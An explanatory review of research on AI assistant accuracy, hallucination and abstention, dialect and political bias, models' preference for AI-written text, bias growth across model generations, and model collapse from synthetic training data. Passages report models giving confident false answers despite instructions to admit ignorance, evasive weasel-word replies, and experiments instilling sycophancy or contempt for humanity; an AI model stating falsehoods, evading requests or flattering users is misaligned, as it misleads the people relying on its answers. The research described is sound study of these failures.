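The largest assessment of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 responses on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, and context, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of responses,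 with missing, misleading or wrong attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The figure for accuracy problems is 20%, though news reports often quote the 45% as an error rate. Even the 20% includes outdated answers, such as naming Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, since assistants compete with them for readers and use their work, but they were also well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their reporting. The percentages describe assistants from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old.

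Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, reach more people than any of these assistants did. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes a study in which the AI company Oumi tested them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The computer scientist David Bader told The Deep View that scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate. Google reported more than two billion monthly users in July 2025. If each of them read one summary a month and 1% of the summaries were wrong, 20 million people would receive a wrong answer every month. But more users also means more people receiving correct answers. The harm depends on how the summaries compare with the pages people would otherwise have read, and on whether people still click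 through to check.

### Error rates and indifference

An error rate alone is weak evidence of whether a system is indifferent to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a bullshitter is often right, so on their account Fable 5.2 would be no less indifferent to truth if it scored 100% instead of 79%.

The change since 2025 does matter on Wyatt's output-based account, under which a system bullshits in a context if it produces bullshit there more often than not. In November 2025, 33 of the 36 models came close to meeting that standard, giving at least as many wrong answers as right ones on these questions. Fable 5.2 gives more than six correct answers for every wrong one.

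The pattern of abstentions is better evidence of whether output depends on what a model registers as true, but the hallucination rate measures this badly. Consider a model that answers everything and gets 60 questions in 100 right. If it declined half the questions at random, it would give 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 29%, although its decisions about when to answer would still be unrelated to the truth. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original version of the test, 1%, probably because it declined almost everything it was asked. To detect selective abstention, testers would have to ask a model the same questions with and without the option to decline. If the questions it declines are mostly ones it gets wrong when it has to answer, it is using information about its own knowledge.

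Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers are harder to interpret. Its instructions stated that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, yet when it failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer more than half the time. The test does not record confidence, so its results cannot distinguish guesses from honest mistakes.

The gap between 4% and 57% is evidence against one version of the charge, that language models by their nature must state falsehoods when they lack an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 are both large language models and received the same instructions. Their different behaviour suggests an effect of choices developers made in training, as DeVilling's account of the reward would predict, although the scores are not enough to identify those choices.

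Few people, however, tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one, and a model that declines to answer when its instructions invite it to may answer more freely without that invitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

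## Bias in model outputs and its growth when models learn from models

Bias is a consistent skew in one direction, which an error rate doesn't show because it only counts wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked again for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave a different date, which showed that it was guessing. A biased model repeats the same skew when asked again, so neither repeated sampling nor semantic entropy reveals it. To detect it, testers have to change one feature of the input, keep the rest the same and compare the outputs.

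The bias may be invisible to any one user. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts that people had written on disputed topics, including 400 on feminism. On average, the rewritten posts were more favourable to their topic than the originals, except on atheism, where they were less favourable. Each person would have seen only a better-written version of their own post. Asking for the model's opinion would not have revealed the bias either, because the models in the study gave favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

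### Corpus, preferences and sampling

*AI biases as asymmetries* points out that language models depend on asymmetries in how words occur together, so an asymmetry is a fault only relative to a standard, such as factual accuracy or equal treatment. A harmful asymmetry can come from the corpus, from the preferences developers use in post-training, or from how the program samples its output.

Bias already present in a base model most likely comes from its training corpus. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced completions that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

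Preference training can add a bias or strengthen an existing one. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, partly because quality filters remove it. Reward models then often score text in the dialect lower. The pattern was less uniform in Yang's *The Dialect Tax* (2026), where reward models scored isolated words from the dialect higher than words found only in standard English, but penalised the dialect in longer passages, by amounts that varied with the task and model.

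Sampling can exaggerate whatever the model has learned. Suppose "he" follows "The professor said that" 70% of the time in the corpus and "she" 30%, and the model learns these frequencies exactly. At a temperature of 1, it writes "he" 70% of the time. At 0.5, it writes "he" 84% of the time, and if the program always chooses the most likely word, it never writes "she".

### Falsehoods copied from people

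A corpus also contains mistakes that many people make. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, from the GPT-3 generation, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that imitate text better also imitate its errors better. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models with objectives other than imitating text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger.

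Later evidence supports them, since Kalai and colleagues report that post-training has reduced such errors. A current model's score on the original questions would be hard to interpret, because they have been public since 2021 and may be in its training data. Less well-known errors could also persist. *Same child, different risk* describes a test in which four commercial chatbots repeated debunked medical claims about race, although that test dates from 2023.

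### Judgements about speakers of a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of hidden bias. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Some experiments used 2,019 tweets with standard English translations, so that only the dialect differed, and others used unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

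The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These rates do not predict real verdicts, since a court would not decide a case on a tweet, but the dialect should have made no difference. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

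The same models were much more positive when asked directly about African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, and rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for explicit questions about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt didn't mention race, the average for speakers of African American English rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be chance. The researchers argue that developers trained the models to avoid open racism but included no examples that taught them to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

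Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably, and the difference generally grew when they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. In DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 52% larger, but other versions of Llama showed smaller effects in the side-by-side test than Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the largest differences were for "articulation" and "incoherence", traits that people often judge by closeness to standard English, so these differences are weaker evidence of prejudice than a difference in "intelligence".

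Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the effect for about half of the traits when the model saw one tweet at a time. In side-by-side comparisons the effect shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

These models date from 2024. The evidence on newer ones concerns how well they work for speakers of the dialect, not how they judge those speakers. Yang gave several model families, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in both dialects, and all did worse on the African American English versions. How the models split words into tokens did not explain the gap. When Yang made nine open models read the text one character at a time, the gap in accuracy widened in five and narrowed in four.

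### Political slant

Researchers have no similarly clear standard for politics, because people disagree about where the neutral point lies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written from five positions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for five faults:

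- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's rhetoric
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

GPT-4o and o3 scored at worst 0.107 and 0.138 on a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts shifted the replies more than charged conservative ones did.

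OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of those.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test designed more like the dialect studies. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for persuasive essays, and checks whether the model answers both with equal depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but GPT-5's grades matched its grades on 92% of a sample. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions,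 which include a request for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without standing instructions.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Such evasion matters because *Machine Bullshit* found that weasel words were the most common form of misleading speech in political contexts. The test also measures symmetry rather than truth, so if the evidence clearly favours one side, two equally persuasive essays would earn full marks even though one defends a falsehood.

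Both companies were testing their own products, and the models are now about a year old. Outside research is less favourable. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. Users' perceptions depend on their own politics as well as on the text, but not on a developer's definition of balance.

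### A preference for AI-written text

Models also tend to choose things described by other models over things described by people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between an item with a human-written description and one with an AI-written description, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often models and people chose the AI-written version.

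| Item and author of the AI text | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The difference for products is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. People also preferred GPT-4's text for papers and films, so part of the models' preference there may reflect better writing.

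Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the results to test whether each model favoured its own prose. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the choosing model's habits (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The five models therefore largely shared a preference for model-written text. Żatuchin has an interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but he used public data and reproduced every published figure. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

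If each model favoured its own outputs, developers could partly cancel the bias by using several different models to select training data. But models that share a preference would all skew the data in the same direction.

### How a tilt can grow between generations

Bias can grow when developers train a model on text from an earlier one. The example of the professor shows how:

1. The human corpus has "he" in 70% of cases, and the first model learns this frequency.
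2. Developers generate text at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the share to 84%.
3. That text becomes the training data for a second model, which learns 84% as the normal frequency.
4. Sampling from the second model at the same temperature raises the share to 97%, and the third model's output has "he" more than 99.8% of the time.

This assumes that each model learns the frequencies exactly and trains only on its predecessor's output. Growth is much slower at higher temperatures. At 0.9, five rounds raise the share from 70% to about 81%. At 1, sampling adds no systematic bias, although rare words can still disappear by chance. Selecting outputs with a biased reward model would have a similar effect to a low temperature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on such data may exaggerate its teacher's social biases.

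Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that training models on earlier models' outputs could reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities, even when the original data were unbiased. In their simulations, fairness improved when they assembled training batches that represented the groups properly, a correction they call algorithmic reparation.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote synthetic biographies, trained on them and repeated the cycle five times. In some runs it continued the openings of real biographies, and in others it wrote new ones after reading three examples. The researchers either kept training the same model or restarted each round from the same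 earlier version.

The bias score measures how differently the model performs for men and women when asked to identify the profession in real biographies. For example, recognising female nurses more often than male ones raises the score. The score is the average of the squared differences across professions, and it was 13.18 before any training on synthetic data. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model initially scored 42.1% on this test, where guessing would score about 25%.

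| Training method | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds | MMLU after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, real openings | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Same model, new biographies | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Restarted, real openings | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Restarted, new biographies | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.3% |

The gap grew in the first round of every run, when MMLU scores had hardly changed. Existing associations strengthened, with nurses more closely tied to women and professors to men. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can increase before the usual signs of damage appear, and that restarting partly prevents the increase. Restarting did so in the runs with real openings, but with new biographies the restarted model ended with the larger gap, perhaps because the other model had deteriorated so far that it was worse at recognising everyone.

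Other tendencies do not necessarily grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. They counted a trait as growing if it rose by at least 15 points out of 100, which happened in only 12 of the 270 runs that used generated documents. In the rest, the trait stayed about the same or faded. When traits did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually produced almost nothing but emojis.

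Preference training gave a different result. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its latest outputs over the original model's, traits often grew until they reached an extreme. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. The two studies measured different things, so a gap in recognising professions could widen without any change large enough for Roe and colleagues to count. Both used far less data than pretraining does, so neither shows how fast bias would grow in a commercial model trained on a mixture of human and synthetic text.

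### Bias and indifference to truth

A model can reproduce its corpus faithfully and still misrepresent the world, but a biased answer is not necessarily bullshit. A prejudiced juror may care a great deal about reaching the right verdict and still be wrong in the same direction every time. Similarly, a model that repeats a misconception has a low Bullshit Index if its answers match its internal beliefs.

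Evidence of indifference has to come from cases where something irrelevant to the truth changes the answer. The dialect trials are such a case, since grammar is not evidence of guilt. The preference for AI-written text is less clear evidence. The models wrote their product descriptions from facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human ones, so there was little factual difference for a model to ignore. Pairing the better product with the plainer description would test whether good prose can outweigh the facts.

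## How model collapse happens

Even when a program samples from a model without systematic bias, rare words can be missing by chance from the text the next model learns from. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues treat this as the basic case of model collapse. They define collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. In what they call early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, meaning whatever is rare in the data. In late collapse, its output converges on something that hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

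Sina Alemohammad and colleagues studied the same loop in image generators and called the result "going MAD", after mad cow disease, which spread through feed made from other cattle. A follow-up paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), defines full MADness as a distance from the real data that grows without limit. If the distance levels off above the first model's, the paper counts the problem as mitigated but not prevented. By these definitions, a model that loses some rare words and then stabilises has undergone early collapse without going fully MAD.

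### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical. A finite sample never exactly matches the distribution it was drawn from, and it may miss rare items altogether. This error shrinks as the sample grows.

Expressivity error comes from limits on what a type of model can represent. If the data have two separate peaks and the model is a single bell curve, the model will put a lot of probability in the valley between the peaks, however much data it receives. Without other errors, this error occurs only in the first generation, because a second bell curve can match the first one perfectly.

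Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best model of a given type even with unlimited data. The choice of objective and the biases of the optimisation method both contribute.

Each new model trains on its predecessor's output, so it learns the predecessor's errors and adds its own. These errors sometimes cancel out, but more often they compound. A more flexible network doesn't necessarily help, because it can fit the noise in a sample more closely as well as the signal.

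### A rare category and a shrinking spread

Suppose one item in 1,000 belongs to a rare category, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. The chance that a sample of 1,000 items from the model contains none from the category is (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 0.37. If the next model learns its frequencies only from a sample with none, it gives the category a probability of zero. It will never produce an item from the category, so the category cannot reappear in later samples.

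The category might instead appear two or three times, and the next model would then overestimate it. Its average frequency over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 0.001, but the chance that it has vanished rises to about 53% by the second sample and 84% by the tenth. A category with a probability of 0.01 is much less likely to vanish at first, since a sample of 1,000 misses it only about once in 23,000 attempts. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. If the process runs long enough, only one category remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each category's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability.

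Facts that appear only once in a corpus, such as many of the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, are like the rare category in this example. Loss is slightly less permanent in a neural network, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A lost item could in principle return, though it may be too improbable to matter.

The other example shows how spread shrinks when each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate averages only 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%. A few runs with unusually high variance pull that average up, and a typical run keeps only about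 13%.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate and keeps the average variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a run's variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, with probability 1, while the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. The variance shrinks because chance fluctuations multiply. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. With the corrected estimate, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations.

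Larger samples greatly slow the process. With 10,000 numbers per generation, even the uncorrected estimate keeps 99% of the variance on average after 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues find that the spread vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples per generation.

### The experiment with OPT-125m

In their language model experiments, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The pretrained model had a perplexity of 115 on WikiText-2, and fine-tuning on the real text reduced this to 34.

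They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They continued for nine generations after the model trained on real text and repeated the experiment five times. They generated text with beam search, keeping the five most probable continuations at each step, which favours common phrasing.

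When they trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points, to between the mid-fifties and about 60. In the other version, they trained for ten epochs and included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance declined only slightly. Because the two versions differ in training time as well as data, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the original text.

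Later models generated more text that the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also generated some text that the first model would almost never have produced, which suggests that errors had accumulated.

One prompt was a passage on who designed medieval English church towers. The model trained on real text continued with "Revival architecture such as St. John's Cathedral in London". The first model trained on generated text wrote about St. Peter's Basilica "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. The model trained on real text was also unreliable, dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century, so collapse worsened an existing weakness.

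To test whether repetition like that in the lists caused the whole effect, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated text during generation. The penalty led the models to produce less suitable continuations, and perplexity became twice as high as in the original experiment.

Beam search isn't the explanation either. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran a similar experiment with the same model and dataset, but sampled at a temperature of 1 and gave the model no human text as a prompt. Perplexity began at 47. The table shows perplexity after ten generations, and how many of the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) in the first training corpus were still in the last one.

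| Share of new human text | Perplexity | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Le also used books by Darwin and Melville to train much simpler models, which predict each word from the previous two. Without new human text, these models lost about four in five rare words in 12 generations. Using the same reasoning as in the rare-category example, Le could predict the loss in every generation to within three percentage points from sampling error alone.

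By that calculation, OPT-125m should have kept only 33% of rare words, but it kept 59%, probably because Le restarted each generation from the original pretrained model, which had learned many rare words from human text. A test on abstracts of research papers supports this explanation. When each model instead continued from its predecessor's parameters, it predicted rare words less well and was still getting worse after ten generations, while the restarted models had levelled off. However, restarting may only slow the decline. *SIGMA* (2026) tested up to 50 generations and found that the variety of the output kept shrinking slightly, even though every generation began from the same base model.

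### How far this is from practice

OPT-125m has less than a three-thousandth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, and WikiText-2 is tiny beside a pretraining corpus. Shumailov and colleagues studied fine-tuning because repeatedly training a language model from scratch would have been too expensive. In their harsher version, each model learned only from the unfiltered output of the model before it. A developer would normally still have the old human text, and could add synthetic data to it or check the synthetic data first.

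One round of synthetic data can help in large-scale pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned faster from a mixture of natural text and text that another model had rephrased. Mixtures with newly generated, textbook-style material did worse, especially when there was little data. The OPT experiment is good evidence that the mechanism operates in language models, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in commercial models.

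### What missing tails do to scaling

Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls predictably as the model or its training data grows. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines how these laws change when part of the data is synthetic. According to the paper, generated text is missing everything rarer than some threshold, so the tail is cut off rather than thinned evenly. Finite sampling has this effect, and so do common generation settings. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) notes that low temperatures and short lists of candidate tokens also remove rare material from the output.

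A simplified case shows how cutting off rare facts limits what a model gains from more data. Suppose a fact's frequency is proportional to one over the square of its rank, so the second most common fact appears a quarter as often as the first. A model answers a question correctly if the fact appeared in its training data, and incorrectly otherwise. With 10,000 examples of human text, it would get about 0.7% of questions wrong, and with a million, only 0.07%. But if the training text contains only the 100 most common facts, the model will always get at least 0.6% of questions wrong, because that share of questions is about other facts. Increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to a million would then hardly reduce the error.

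If each generation shortens the tail a little, this minimum error rises. A workshop version of *A Tale of Tails* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reports results from an arithmetic task and from text generation with Llama 2 that fit the theory. It also describes "un-learning", in which a later generation loses a skill that an earlier one had. The loss is probably less abrupt in practice than in the simplified case, because a model that has learned a general rule, such as how to add, does not need to have seen every example.

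### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strong Model Collapse* that synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model, even when it makes up only one part in 1,000 of the data.

The estimation of an average works similarly. Suppose that measurements vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and that 0.1% of them are synthetic and on average 1 too high. With n measurements, the expected squared error is approximately

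1/n + 0.001².

The first term is the error due to chance, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the error due to bias from the synthetic measurements, which stays at 0.000001 as long as their share doesn't change. At 1,000 measurements, the bias is negligible. At one million, the two terms are equal, and adding more data can at most halve the total error. If 10% of the measurements were synthetic, the terms would be equal at 100 measurements.

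"Collapse" therefore means something different here than in the OPT experiment. It means that adding data stops improving the model. There is no series of model generations, rare items need not disappear, and the model may still be very accurate. With a synthetic share of 0.1%, the improvement could stop only after the model is far more accurate than anyone needs.

The theorem covers supervised regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from examples with known answers. It assumes that the synthetic answers differ systematically from the real ones, that they don't improve as the dataset grows, and that their share stays fixed. If the share shrinks towards zero, the limit disappears. For a language model, these assumptions could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, since a developer might remove the worst synthetic text, but the synthetic share of the web might also increase.

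Xie and Hu write that larger models are more prone to amplifying collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues derive this for a simplified kind of neural network, but only up to the size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. Beyond that size, which may be extremely large for very large datasets, larger models may reduce the damage without preventing it entirely. They also ran experiments with language models and image networks. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the language model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on simple stories, so it was about the same size as the model in the OPT experiment.

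### Image generators and the loss of typical examples

Work from 2026 describes more precisely how errors build up when each generation receives some new real data. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If α is the share of new real data in each generation and ε_k² measures the error that generation k adds, the distance from the real data after N generations is roughly proportional to

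Σ (1 − α)^(2(N − 1 − k))·ε_k², for k from 0 to N − 1,

apart from a constant bias term. Old errors therefore fade. With 10% real data, an error from ten generations ago still counts for 12% of its original size, and with 50% it counts for about a millionth. If every generation adds the same error, the total levels off at about 5.3 times that error with 10% real data, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%.

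The formula requires the error in each generation to be small, which may take an enormous number of samples when the data are complex. It also implies that the distance from the real data never falls to zero while each generation adds new errors. In a test on artificial data with several clusters, the output with 10% real data became more spread out over 20 generations instead of narrowing. A check that measures only loss of variety could miss this kind of drift.

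Counts of rare items can also be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. Each round used 72 new real images and 56 from the previous model. In one version, the researchers added random variation to the generated images before reusing them. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but clear, typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the added variation. The variation had caused the classifier to label some T-shirts as bags and had made the actual bags less recognisable.

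Zhang and colleagues forecast such losses without running the full sequence. They trained many models for one generation, recorded how the output depended on the number of rare examples in the training data, and used this to calculate what would happen over six generations. For the bags, they predicted a 34.6% risk that typical examples would lose more than half their share, and this happened in 35.4% of the test runs. Across four settings, the predictions were off by an average of about three percentage points. In separate tests on simple two-dimensional data, the method worked for nine of ten types of model but failed for one whose behaviour kept changing between generations.

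The method estimates the risk for a category that researchers choose in advance. It cannot search a corpus for the facts most likely to vanish, and nobody has shown that it works for language models.

### Fluent text that loses facts

A language model can collapse without producing nonsense. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, restarting from the base model each time and training on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. They used moderate sampling settings. Even in the last generation, a program could analyse the grammar of at least 94% of the text.

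Some of its structure had nevertheless changed. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. The score rose to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They explain the rise by comparing the models to people who make a language more regular as they learn it from one another. Without pressure to communicate, regularity eventually turns into uniformity. An early measurement could therefore look like an improvement to anyone monitoring a model.

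Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, draw on earlier research to warn that readers will not notice the decline, because a model's writing stays grammatical and confident after its factual accuracy falls. Their own small experiment found no loss of accuracy from synthetic data, but it used only one generation of that data and so could not show the effect of repeated generations.

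Le tested the loss of facts directly. The training text described 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. It mentioned some of them hundreds of times and half of them about once. OPT-125m named the right city for 55% of the people when trained only on new, accurate text. When 30% of the text was new and 70% came from the previous model, it named the right city for only 19%. The copying lost most of what the model could have learned, even though the facts stayed the same and new text in every generation repeated some of them.

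The result depended on how Le trained the models. When each generation continued from its predecessor's parameters, accuracy rose to 65%, higher than with entirely new text, because the model added to what it had already learned. But when each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, these models named an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for models that restarted and at most 3% for those trained only on new text.

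Le's test always took the model's most probable city as its answer, so a model that had lost a fact could not decline to answer. The wrong answers also were of two kinds. When the facts were fixed, a model that had lost someone's city was in much the same position as DeepSeek-V3 when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. An outdated city, by contrast, accurately repeats something that used to be true. Frankfurt's concept of bullshit fits this second kind of error poorly, but the answer is no more useful to someone who needs the current address.

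## When training on synthetic data degrades models and when it does not

In most collapse experiments, researchers discard all or nearly all of the old data before training the next model, whereas developers would normally keep it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement, in which each generation's data replaces the earlier data, with accumulation, in which it is added to the earlier data.

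### Replacement and accumulation

Their mathematical case is linear regression. A model estimates d unknown coefficients from T noisy measurements, then generates T new measurements with fresh noise of variance σ², from which the next model learns. After n generations, the expected squared error is

replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n,

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

When each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every model inherits all the earlier noise and adds its own. When the data accumulate instead, generation i's data make up only 1/i of the pool at the time they are added. Their noise therefore moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. Over any number of generations, these additions total less than π²/6, or about 1.64, times what a single generation adds under replacement.

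The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error. Because accumulation also provides more data, the second row shows replacement with a synthetic dataset that grows to the same size as the pool. The last row uses the same formula for the case where every added measurement is real.

| Training data | 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, constant size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
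| Replacement, growing size | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulation | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Real data only, growing size | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models with 9 to 126 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The figures are cross-entropy on held-out stories, so lower is better.

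| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Fourth, replacement with growing size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 made the results of replacing data far worse, and the small GPT-2's loss reached 9.85 by the tenth generation. When data accumulated instead, the loss at that temperature was still 1.75 in the fourth generation.

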